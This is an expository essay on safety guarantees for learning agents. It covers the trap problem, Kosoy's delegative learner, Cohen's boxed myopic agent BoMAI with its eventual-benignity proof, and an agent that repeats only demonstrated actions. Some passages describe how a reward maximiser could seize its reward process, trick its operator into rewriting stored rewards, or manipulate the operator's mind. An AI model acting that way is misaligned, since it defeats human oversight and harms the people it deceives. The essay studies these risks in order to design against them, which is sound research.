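# Asymptotic safety in value learning, and whether an agent that repeats only demonstrated actions is safe

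## The question and the setting

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices. Such an agent can do harm before it has gathered the evidence that an action is harmful, and what it learns afterwards cannot undo permanent harm. A simple safeguard would restrict the agent to actions it has already seen a human take in the same situation. The question for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents act as people intend, is whether an agent restricted in this way is safe and, if so, from what point.

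The question comes from an online discussion in 2019. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, had shown in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that, under four assumptions, a certain agent becomes "benign" in the limit of unbounded experience. In a later post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), Cohen wished for an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime. He argued that even a well-designed learner of human values could not have that guarantee with probability 1, because there is always some chance that a freak hardware error will mislead it. Vanessa Kosoy replied that her own design, the delegative reinforcement learner, was safe "not just asymptotically". Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was about to present the design at a workshop on safe machine learning, as MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced that April. Her agent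 can hand a decision over to a human advisor. Cohen asked whether it therefore takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the human take that action there, which seemed to him "the root of all the safety guarantees". Kosoy answered "Not quite" and explained that her agent also generalises from what it has observed.

The copying rule in Cohen's question is simpler than Kosoy's algorithm and can be analyzed exactly. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the human take that action in that state. Otherwise, it asks the human to choose.

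### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a meter reading, and chooses an action from a fixed list. The history is the full record of the agent's past actions and observations. A state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next, so also knowing the history would not improve predictions.

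A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment in terms of such states. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action, and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent does on each step. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

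As a small example, a cleaning robot has two states, "charged" and "low", and two actions, "clean" and "dock". If the robot cleans while charged, it earns 1; its battery then stays charged with probability 0.9 and drops to low with probability 0.1. If it docks, it earns 0 and starts the next step charged. If it tries to clean on a low battery, it earns 0 and the battery stays low.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The robot's best policy is to clean when charged and dock when low, which earns on average 10 points in every 11 steps. Sometimes a policy has to depend on the whole history. Suppose the battery wears out with repeated charging and the robot sees only a green or red light. The light then doesn't fully describe the situation, and the robot can estimate the wear only from its record of past dockings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*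 (Leike, 2016) defines a policy as a function from histories to actions because it studies environments that the agent observes only in part and that may have infinitely many states. The history can always serve as the state, but it grows with every step, so the agent never meets the same history twice in one lifetime.

Theorists compare rewards at different times by multiplying a reward *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Distant rewards count for more when γ is closer to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) multiplies such sums by 1 − γ, so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1.

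Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a reference policy. Kosoy's reference is the best policy for the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with the human who helps it, whether or not that human acts optimally. The demonstrator is that human, or any other trusted policy whose actions the agent observes and can ask for. Kosoy calls it the "advisor", and Plaut and colleagues call it the "mentor". A query is a step on which the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. Kosoy calls this delegation.

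The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in. It may hold several hypotheses, each a complete description of the environment and, in Kosoy's design, of the demonstrator's policy. The prior is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before observing anything. The posterior is the probability after the observations. To compute it, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The cleaning robot might think it equally likely that a step of cleaning drains the battery with probability 0.1 or with probability 0.5. If the battery then survives one step, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

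### Value learning, imitation and reinforcement learning

Cohen's post concerns value learning, Kosoy's agent is a reinforcement learner, and the copying rule looks like imitation. These three approaches differ in what the agent gets from people.

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward as input and tries to maximise it. A value learner receives no reward and instead infers what people want from what they do and say, then acts on its conclusions. The most far-reaching version is to learn all of human values, or write them down, and give them to an AI to maximise. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, describes this as the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety. Cohen's argument makes a generous assumption of this kind, that designers have already worked out what counts as evidence for the utility function, or numerical ranking of outcomes, that humanity would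 endorse on reflection.

An imitator learns to predict what a person would do and then does that, without needing a theory of what people want. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) discusses imitators that use supervised learning, which fits a program to examples, in this case examples of human behaviour.

If someone vacuums a room every week but never under the sofa, an imitator will skip that spot too. A value learner has to decide whether the person doesn't mind the dust there or can't move the sofa, and it may decide wrongly. A reinforcement learner rewarded for each gram of dust collected will move the sofa, but it might also discover that it gets even more reward by emptying the bag onto the carpet and vacuuming up the same dust again.

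In Kosoy's own work, an agent needs a better demonstrator to learn what is valuable than to learn only what is safe. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier design, the demonstrator knows both the environment and the reward, and the agent knows neither. The agent must therefore infer from the demonstrator's choices both what is valuable and what is dangerous. Kosoy obtained a regret bound for that setting, but only by assuming that the demonstrator is more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the agent sees the reward directly, and it can learn what is safe from a demonstrator who merely stays out of danger.

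The copying rule limits which actions the agent may take without the demonstrator, but not how it chooses among them, so it doesn't exactly fit any of the three descriptions. An imitator tries to match how often the demonstrator takes each action, whereas a reinforcement learner under the copying rule could always take whichever demonstrated action yields the most reward.

### The trap

The cleaning robot can undo any mistake by docking once. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes something similar, and Kosoy's paper opens with an example that shows how much depends on this assumption. The agent starts in a state *s*₁. As long as it takes action *a*, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state *s*₂, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. This state is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover the lost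 value.

Kosoy also defines exactly which actions avoid traps. Each action available in a state has a best value that the agent can still achieve after taking it, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The safe actions are those for which this value has the highest limit as γ approaches 1. In *s*₁ the limit is 1 after *a* and 0 after *b*. For the cleaning robot it is 10/11 after either action in either state, so the robot cannot act unsafely in this sense, even if it cleans badly. Damage counts as a trap only if it lowers the long-run reward the agent can achieve.

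An agent that knew the transition rule would take *a*. But there is a second possible world, identical except that the two actions are swapped.

| | Agent takes *a* first | Agent takes *b* first |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | can earn 1 on every step | earns 0 for ever |
| World 2 | earns 0 for ever | can earn 1 on every step |

Before its first action, the agent has observed nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so whatever its method, it takes *a* with the same probability *p* in both. It falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − *p* in World 1 and *p* in World 2. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. An agent that falls in on the first step loses all reward, so every learner has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds, for every value of γ. The agent can minimize its worst-case regret across the two worlds by choosing its first action with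 a fair coin toss and repeating that action if it gives reward.

More intelligence or computing power would not help, because the agent lacks information. A prior does not help by itself either. An agent that gives World 1 a probability of 0.99 will take *a*, which is right in World 1 and ruinous in World 2. This prior makes the agent safer only if its designers had some reason to favour World 1, in which case the safety comes from their knowledge. After the first reward, the posterior puts all its weight on the true world, but if the agent's first action was the wrong one, it has already lost everything it could lose.

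The argument predates Kosoy's paper. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) described two environments in which the first action leads to either "heaven" or "hell". The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, and he concluded that no single system can do well in both. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

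### Ways round the problem, and what a demonstrator adds

One response is to change how the agent is scored. Hutter proposed counting the fatal choice as a single wrong decision, arguing that nobody deserves much blame for a mistake made with too little information. An agent then does well if the share of its decisions that are wrong tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that such scores count an agent in hell as a success, since all actions there are equally good.

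Other results assume that no traps exist, or that the environment returns to its starting state at intervals. Kosoy objects that these assumptions do not fit surgery, rescue work or spacecraft control, at least where no simulation is faithful enough to train in. The algorithms behind these results can also be dangerous when the assumptions fail. Many explore by occasionally acting at random, and Kosoy observes that they end up entering every trap they encounter. In World 1, an agent that picks one of the two actions at random on 1 step in 100, and otherwise takes *a*, chooses *b* with probability 0.005 per step. Its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

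The remaining routes give the agent knowledge that it could not safely gather. Designers might tell it in advance which actions are catastrophic, or give it one option that they know is harmless. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that can always abstain for a reward of 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Abstaining is safe, but if everything the agent meets is far from familiar, it has no safe way to learn when acting would be better. In the two-world example, an added "wait" action would protect the agent for as long as it waited, but an agent that waited for ever would get the same reward as in the trap.

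Kosoy's case for a human demonstrator starts from the fact that if a person can perform a task, somebody already has the knowledge it requires. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the machine. Much of it is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, so Kosoy would rather have the agent ask for it than have somebody write out a specification.

In the two-world example, one query is enough if the demonstrator knows which world it is in and takes *a* in World 1 and *b* in World 2. The agent's first move, the query, must be the same in both worlds, but its consequences differ because the demonstrator's action depends on which world it is in. From the second step on, the copying rule permits the action the agent has just seen, and repeating it earns 1 forever. The agent is safe in both worlds from its first step, with no regret and one query.

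That safety depends entirely on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator mistakes one world for the other with probability 0.05, the agent will enter the trap with probability 0.05, which is still much better than a coin toss. The example also has only one state in which the choice of action matters. In an environment with thousands of such states, an agent under the copying rule cannot use an answer from one of them to act in another.

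## What a guarantee in the limit says

In the two-world example, one query to a well-informed demonstrator makes the agent safe from its first step. Theorems about learning agents usually guarantee less. Some apply only after a certain step, and some give no way to work out which step that is.

### Four guarantees

Suppose designers have settled which actions count as unsafe. They might use Kosoy's definition, under which an action is unsafe if it gives up long-run value that the agent could have kept. If the agent runs forever, each possible run is an endless sequence of actions, and a safety guarantee is a statement about the probability of certain runs.

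| Guarantee | Exact statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime safety with probability 1 | The probability that the agent never acts unsafely is 1. | Nothing, if its assumptions hold |
| Lifetime safety with probability 1 − δ | The probability that the agent never acts unsafely is at least 1 − δ, for a stated δ. | The remaining runs |
| Finite-time bound | For every δ > 0 there is a known step T(δ) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never acts unsafely after T(δ). | Everything up to T(δ) |
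| Asymptotic safety | With probability 1 there is a step after which the agent never acts unsafely. | Everything up to that step, and when it comes |

Theorists call finite-time bounds PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to δ, and "approximately" refers to a tolerance ε, because most of these results concern performance and allow any behaviour that loses at most ε in value.

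Lifetime safety with probability 1 implies the other three guarantees. A finite-time bound implies asymptotic safety, because if unsafe actions stop with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ, they stop with probability 1. Asymptotic safety implies only that a suitable T(δ) exists for every δ, because the chance that unsafe actions continue beyond step *t* must fall to 0 as *t* grows. Nobody knows the value of T(δ), and it may be far larger in one environment than in another.

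Lifetime safety with probability 1 − δ does not fit into this order, because it neither implies asymptotic safety nor follows from it. An agent that always acts safely in 99 per cent of runs and does harm forever in the rest has the lifetime guarantee for δ = 0.01, but it isn't asymptotically safe. Asymptotic safety still holds if an agent always acts unsafely on its first step and never again, but that agent has no lifetime guarantee. When harm is permanent, a lifetime guarantee with a small δ is worth more than asymptotic safety because it covers the first step.

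In the two-world example, the agent that tosses a coin satisfies a finite-time bound with T = 1 for every δ, even though it loses everything in half of its runs. This is because every action in the trap has the same value, so none of them is unsafe by Kosoy's definition. A bound that starts at step T helps only if something else keeps the agent out of traps until then.

### Rarer errors and a last error

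If an agent is asymptotically safe, the probability that it acts unsafely at step *n* tends to 0 as *n* grows. An agent can meet this condition without being asymptotically safe, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

Suppose an agent makes an irreversible error at step *n* with probability 1/*n*², for *n* = 2, 3, 4 and so on, independently at each step. The chance that it never errs is the product of its chances of getting through each step. Each factor splits in two:

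1 − 1/*n*² = (*n* − 1)/*n* × (*n* + 1)/*n*

The probability that the agent makes no error through step *N* is the product of these factors from *n* = 2 to *n* = *N*. The fractions 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* cancel to 1/*N*, and the fractions 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (*N* + 1)/*N* cancel to (*N* + 1)/2. The product is therefore (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), which tends to 1/2 as *N* grows.

If the risk is 1/*n* instead, each factor is (*n* − 1)/*n* and the product is 1/*N*, which tends to 0. This agent is certain to err eventually, even though its risk per step also tends to 0.

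| Step *N* | Chance of no error so far, risk 1/*n*² | Chance of no error so far, risk 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

The connection to asymptotic safety is easier to see if the agent can survive its errors and make more of them. With a risk of 1/*n*², the expected number of errors over an endless lifetime is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64, so the number of errors is finite with probability 1. With a risk of 1/*n*, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, and the errors never stop. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, errors stop with probability 1 if the risks have a finite sum, and continue forever with probability 1 if the sum is infinite and the steps are independent.

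So the agent with risk 1/*n*² is asymptotically safe, yet half of its runs end in an irreversible error. Most of the danger comes early, since the chance of an error is 0.45 by step 10 and 0.5 over the whole run. If a human chooses every action before step *m*, the same cancellation gives the agent a chance of (*m* − 1)/*m* of never erring afterwards. Supervision up to step 99 thus raises the chance of lifetime safety from 50 to 99 per cent. Designers can make this calculation only if they know how fast the risk falls. Knowing only that the errors eventually stop would not help them, because that is also true of an agent that behaves disastrously for its first billion steps.

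### The cosmic-ray argument

Cohen's argument in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* is directed at the strongest of these guarantees, lifetime safety with probability 1. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent does value learning properly: it knows what counts as evidence about human values.
2. Such an agent could come to accept almost any utility function, depending on what it observes. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that every human is better off dead.
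3. The agent runs on a physical computer, and cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, can flip bits in its memory.
4. With some positive probability, they flip exactly the bits that write this sequence into the memory.
5. The probability that the agent is safe for its entire lifetime is therefore less than 1.

The argument also needs the unstated premise that the agent would act on its false conclusion before any check caught the error. Even then, the conclusion is narrow. If each bit independently had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given hour, and the false record required 100 particular flips, the probability of that record appearing in that hour would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Cohen called such an event "a risk I'm willing to take". He was asking what designers should try to prove if the strongest guarantee is out of reach, and whether they could aim for anything stronger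 than asymptotic safety.

One commenter objected to the title because the lack of a stronger theorem doesn't show that none is possible. Given Cohen's generous first premise, the commenter expected a PAC bound to be available, at least in Markov decision processes, but had not checked the relevant theorems. The cosmic-ray argument doesn't rule out lifetime safety with probability 1 − δ, provided that δ is larger than the chance of a fatal hardware error. Kosoy also answered with a finite bound, on the regret of her delegative agent.

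Another commenter, Greenwood, pointed out that a possible event can have probability 0. If someone draws a number uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, the probability of drawing exactly 1 is 0, even though 1 is a possible value. That example depends on the interval containing infinitely many numbers, whereas the false record needs only finitely many bits. If each required flip has a positive probability regardless of the other bits, the product of those probabilities is also positive, so premise 4 still holds.

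Greenwood also doubted that the universe would last long enough for such an event to become nearly certain. Cohen had originally written that the agent was "not safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1", which some readers took to mean that it was certain to fail. He confirmed that he meant only that the probability of failure was greater than 0, and edited the sentence.

Greenwood's best point was that an agent with more true evidence should need a longer run of false data to change its mind. This matters for asymptotic safety, although it doesn't restore lifetime safety with probability 1, since a short false record could still mislead a young agent. Suppose a false record of fixed length were always enough, and one appeared with the same tiny probability on every step, independently. The probabilities would sum to infinity, so cosmic rays would mislead the agent again and again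 over an endless lifetime. If the necessary length instead grows in proportion to the agent's experience, the probability shrinks geometrically, the sum is finite, and false records eventually stop misleading the agent.

Cohen presumed, without proof, that the value learner is asymptotically safe, and conceded that this was hard to justify without a concrete design. He reasoned that, by the law of large numbers, the proportion of flipped bits converges to a small constant, which a competent learner should be able to allow for. This is plausible for errors scattered through a growing record of observations, but less so for the few bits that hold the agent's current conclusion or its next action. If the chance of a harmful flip in those bits is the same on every step, the risks again sum to infinity, and an agent that runs forever is not asymptotically safe either.

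Cosmic-ray bit flips can affect any computer. They could corrupt a calculator's output, or make an agent under the copying rule take an action that nobody had demonstrated. Theorists normally exclude such faults by assumption. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which presents the agent Cohen had in mind when he wrote the post, assumes that nothing has tampered with the computer and remarks that all results in computer science do the same. If designers make that assumption for a value learner too, the cosmic-ray argument no longer applies to it. The real obstacle to a lifetime guarantee, for Cohen's agent as well as for a value learner, is that every learner starts out ignorant.

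### An agent in a sealed room

That agent is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a reinforcement learner rather than a value learner. Its designers wanted to solve a problem with powerful reward maximisers. If such an agent could seize control of the process that supplies its reward, it could earn the maximum reward forever, and it would have reason to remove anyone who might interfere. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the fuller version of the design and its proofs.

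BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. It runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps and is "myopic", meaning that it chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and each remaining step earns 0. The agent can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then the rewards for the episode are final. Influencing the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it maximises. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no incentive to do so "unambitious".

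The room alone does not make the agent unambitious, because the agent has to learn how the room works and could learn a dangerous model that fits all the data. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so one world-model could treat the reward as the number the operator enters, while another treats it as the number in memory, which somebody could alter later. The two models make identical predictions about everything the agent has seen, as long as nobody has altered the memory. But an agent that planned with the memory model might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that rewrites the stored number.

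The proof that BoMAI eventually avoids such models has three parts, which cover how often the agent asks for help, how accurate its predictions become, and which of several accurate models it prefers. All three depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world-model and the demonstrator's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent considers. The designers suggest satisfying this assumption by including every computable hypothesis, which makes the agent impossible to run in practice.

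### How often the agent asks

The demonstrator is a different person from the operator. In some episodes, the demonstrator chooses all the actions and the agent learns from the result. At the start of each episode, the agent calculates how much it would expect to learn about the world and the demonstrator's policy if the demonstrator took over. It measures this gain as the expected information-theoretic distance between its current posterior and its posterior after the episode. It then hands the episode to the demonstrator with a probability equal to the expected gain multiplied by a constant η, capped at 1.

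The designers left exploration to a person for safety reasons. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained that an agent exploring out of its own curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check whether this was a hidden way to earn reward.

Write *p*ᵢ for the probability that the agent queries in episode *i*. The limited-exploration theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a bound on the squares of these probabilities:

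expected value of (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …) ≤ η*H* / (*w*(μ) × *w*(π))

Here *H* is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. The other two quantities are the prior probabilities of the true world-model μ and the demonstrator's true policy π.

The proof relies on the fact that the information the agent expects to gain over all episodes cannot exceed its initial uncertainty *H*. In each episode, the expected gain is at least the chance of a query, *p*ᵢ, times the expected gain if the agent queries. Since *p*ᵢ is at most η times the gain from a query, this product is at least *p*ᵢ²/η. The expected sum of the squares *p*ᵢ² is therefore at most η*H*. These expectations are calculated from the agent's own beliefs, in which the truth has weight *w*(μ) × *w*(π). Dividing the bound by that weight gives a bound for the real world.

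A finite sum of squares is a weaker property than a finite sum. If *p*ᵢ were 1/*i*, the squares would have a finite sum but the probabilities would not. The agent would query about 14 times in its first million episodes, then more and more rarely, without ever stopping. The theorem allows this but rules out a query rate that stays above some fixed level.

The bound also implies that the expected share of the first *n* episodes that the demonstrator has to play is at most √(*C*/*n*), where *C* is the bound's right-hand side. But *C* can be huge. If the prior gives the true world-model and the true policy a probability of one in a million each, and η*H* is about 1, then *C* is about 10¹², and the bound puts the share below 1 per cent only after about 10¹⁶ episodes. Designers also can't calculate *C* if they don't know which world-model and policy are true.

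### Accurate predictions along the path taken

When it isn't querying, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and plans the episode as if that model were true. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) had already shown that predictions made this way converge to the truth if the true model is in a countable list of candidates. The predictor always uses the model that minimises the length of the model's code plus the length of the data when encoded with that model. With suitable code lengths, this is the most probable model. With probability 1, the total variation distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones tends to 0. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, including events that depend on the whole future.

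Hutter also bounds the expected errors for predictions a fixed number of steps *h* ahead. Summed over all time, they are at most 21 × *h* × 2ᴷ, where *K* is the code length of the true model in bits. For *h* = 1 and a true model of only 100 bits, the bound is about 3 × 10³¹. For predictions about the whole future, the guarantee covers convergence but not its rate.

Cohen and colleagues apply this result to the episodes in which BoMAI acts, and conclude that its predictions about the consequences of its own policy become accurate. They argue separately for the demonstrator's episodes. If the agent's model remained wrong about the consequences of the demonstrator's policy, the agent would expect to learn something from a query. Its query probability would then stay above some positive level, which contradicts the limited-exploration theorem. The agent can therefore eventually predict how much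 reward either policy would earn, and it uses those predictions to choose its plan. With probability 1, for any given margin, its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

Theorists call this kind of convergence "on-policy" because it covers only the courses of action that the agent or the demonstrator follows. An agent can remain wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

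### Eventual benignity

On-policy data cannot separate the true world-model from the memory model, so the prior has to. Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a mathematical idealisation of a computer program. Each machine has an unlimited memory that it can use only between episodes, and a small memory with a fixed number of cells that it can use during an episode. Each additional cell of the small memory multiplies the model's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs three more cells than another starts out a million times less probable, other things being equal.

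This penalty favours models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. The true model can work that way because nothing outside can affect the room before the door opens, so it can calculate what happened outside after the episode ends. A model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world has to keep track of that world during the episode, which takes memory.

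In the paper, a world-model is "benign" if the reward it describes does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. The main premise, called the space-requirements assumption, is that any model that predicts accurately enough on-policy but isn't benign needs more episode memory than the true model.

From this the designers derive the Eventual Benignity theorem. As β tends to 0, the probability that the agent's chosen model is benign in every episode after some point tends to 1. The proof combines three facts:

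- From some episode on, the chosen model is accurate on-policy, by Hutter's theorem.
- Any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model, by assumption.
- From some episode on, the chosen model needs no more memory than the true model, with a probability that tends to 1 as β tends to 0.

If all three hold, a late choice of a model that isn't benign would lead to a contradiction, because that model would need both more memory than the true model and no more than it. To prove the third fact, the designers combine all the models that need more memory than the true model into a single rival. The probability that the data favour this rival over the true model by a factor of *c* or more infinitely often is at most 1/*c*. If β is small enough to give the true model an initial advantage of more than 1,000 to 1, the probability that the rival overtakes it infinitely often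 is below 0.001.

If β is small enough, the theorem therefore gives eventual benignity with a probability close to 1, which is weaker than asymptotic safety as defined above. For larger β, it guarantees no particular probability. Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe BoMAI as "probably asymptotically unambitious". A smaller β brings the probability closer to 1, but it also lowers *w*(μ), the prior probability of the true model, if that model needs much memory. Because *w*(μ) is in the denominator of the bound on queries, a harsher penalty can weaken the assurance about how soon the agent stops relying on its demonstrator.

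The evidence for the space-requirements assumption is thin. The paper that introduces it examines ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, it takes the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores and compares the network's width with the number of variables that describe the task. At the low end, the widths were 8 for a task with three variables and 20 for a task with two. At the high end, they were 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24 variables each. Tasks with more variables tended to have wider networks, but the widths for the two 24-variable tasks differ fourfold, and a network that chooses good actions need not contain an accurate model of its environment. The paper presents the comparison as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, not as proof of it. The assumption concerns a room on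 its own and the same room together with the world outside, and the paper reports no data on such pairs.

Benignity also does not protect the operator. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai objected that a "benign" agent might still manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. Cohen agreed that there was no guarantee about what happens to the operator, and the published title uses "unambitious" instead of "benign".

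### Before the limit

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the possibility that an agent can become safe in the limit by learning from disasters. Whenever the agent acts on a false model's prediction that differs from the true model's, the false model loses probability. The agent can therefore act only finitely many times on a false hope of tampering with its reward. Christiano concluded that asymptotic safety is easier to prove than Cohen had suggested, as long as nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime.

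Cohen replied that he had deliberately looked for a proof that didn't rely on dangerous trial and error. In his design, the prior is supposed to remove the dangerous models without testing the plans they recommend. Christiano accepted that this was the aim but doubted that the design achieved it, because other false models might cause similar trouble and the theorem would still hold. He is right about the theorem, because "There is an episode after which the chosen model is benign" is true both of an agent that never considers a takeover and of one that attempts several before learning that they bring no benefit.

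Christiano also found a case in which the asymptotic result held but the behaviour was bizarre at any realistic time. The original prior penalised world-models that take long to compute. A model could avoid the penalty by including a ready-made table of predictions for the first *N* episodes. The table added only the complexity of specifying *N*, and short programs can specify enormous numbers. Christiano estimated that the penalty would have no effect until *N* exceeded the "busy beaver" number for 10¹² bits, roughly the longest time that any program of that length can run before it stops. Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function. Cohen admitted that he had not noticed how bad the problem was at finite times, and he replaced the prior.

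Supervision at the start does not solve this problem either. Cohen considered letting the demonstrator play the first *E* episodes, with *E* large enough to cover the dangerous period. This would allow time for the prior to help rule out some of the bad models. But the agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate only through episodes in which it acts, so a larger *E* delays that accuracy too. Cohen was still somewhat reassured that an agent in this period would have to be confused to be dangerous, much as a self-driving car can be. He could not think of a model both plausible and dangerous at that stage, but he put little weight on this because it had taken him months to notice the memory model.

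Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can "only offer informal claims" about the time before the agent is almost certainly unambitious. They expect it to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the demonstrator shows it this early on. They also expect this to happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The theorem does not establish this order, though it is plausible for an agent that starts with no data and sees only what the operator types. An agent that had already learned from a large collection of human writing would start with much of the knowledge about the outside world that, on this argument, it is supposed to acquire last.

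## Repeating only demonstrated actions: the proof and its conditions

BoMAI's guarantee begins at an episode that nobody can identify in advance. Under the right conditions, an agent that repeats only demonstrated actions avoids traps from its first step. The proof takes only a few lines, but the conditions it requires are where the difficulty lies.

### The rule and the proof

*D*(*s*) is the set of actions that the agent has so far seen the demonstrator take in state *s*. These sets all start empty. In state *s*, the agent may take any action in *D*(*s*) or query, and it must query if *D*(*s*) is empty. After a query, the agent adds the demonstrator's action to *D*(*s*). Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe this rule and suggest that it may suffice for "a weak agent in a simple environment".

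Suppose that some states are traps, that the agent does not start in one, and that the following premises hold:

1. The environment is a Markov decision process, the agent observes its state in full, and the transition rule never changes.
2. An action has the same effect whether the agent or the demonstrator takes it.
3. The demonstrator answers every query.
4. Outside the traps, the demonstrator never takes an action that has any chance of leading to a trap on the next step.

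Then, with probability 1, the agent never enters a trap.

The proof is by induction on the steps. The first state is not a trap. Suppose the agent has reached a state *s* that is not a trap. It now takes an action that the demonstrator has taken in *s*, either just now in answer to a query or on an earlier step. By premise 4, that action had no chance of leading to a trap when the demonstrator took it. By premises 1 and 2, it has no chance of doing so now. The next state is therefore not a trap either, with probability 1. The exception at each step has probability 0, so the total probability of the exceptions is 0 even over infinitely many steps.

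This is lifetime safety with probability 1, provided that the hardware executes the rule correctly. The proof holds even if there are infinitely many states, but a finite number of states limits the number of queries. An agent that queries only when *D*(*s*) is empty does so at most once per state, so a robot with 500 states makes at most 500 queries in its lifetime.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goal, predictions or intelligence. An agent that always picked the action in *D*(*s*) it expected to do the most damage would still avoid every trap, because the safety comes entirely from the demonstrator. For the same reason, the rule guarantees nothing about reward. If the demonstrator happened to dock when the cleaning robot first asked what to do with a full battery, and the robot never asks again, it will stay in its dock forever.

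Premise 4 is stricter than Kosoy's definition of a safe action, which requires only that no other action be better for long-run value on average. If a patient has a 1 per cent chance of dying with an operation and a 5 per cent chance without it, operating is safe in this sense, although it can still lead to a trap. If her definition replaces premise 4, the same induction shows that every action the agent takes is safe in her sense. The best achievable long-run value then never falls on average, but bad luck can still reduce it.

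### When a condition fails

A self-driving car learns from a driver who sets off when the light turns green, unless a siren is approaching. The car has cameras but no microphone. It sees the driver sometimes set off and sometimes wait at the same green light, so both count as demonstrated actions, and one day it sets off in front of an ambulance. The driver never set off when there was a siren, but the car records a green light with a siren and a green light without one as the same state. The agent's description of the state therefore has to include everything the demonstrator responds to, at least where safety depends on it. A danger that neither the car nor the driver can perceive, such as black ice, violates premise 4 instead, because the driver is then taking the same risk.

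The world also has to stay the same. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a changing environment, an earlier demonstration does not show that the action is still safe in that state. If a person walks across a frozen lake in January, a robot that repeats the action in April would fall through the ice. Designers could add the thickness of the ice to the state. If they don't know what will change, they could add the date, but then no state ever recurs and the agent has to query on every step.

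Kosoy builds the second premise into her definition of a query, in which the advisor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would. In practice, an action's effect can depend on who takes it. A footbridge that holds a 70 kg person may collapse under a 300 kg robot, and drivers who stop for a police officer in the road may not stop for a machine. Adding the actor's identity to the state does not fix this, because the agent has never seen the demonstrator act in a state where the agent is the actor, so it would have to query forever.

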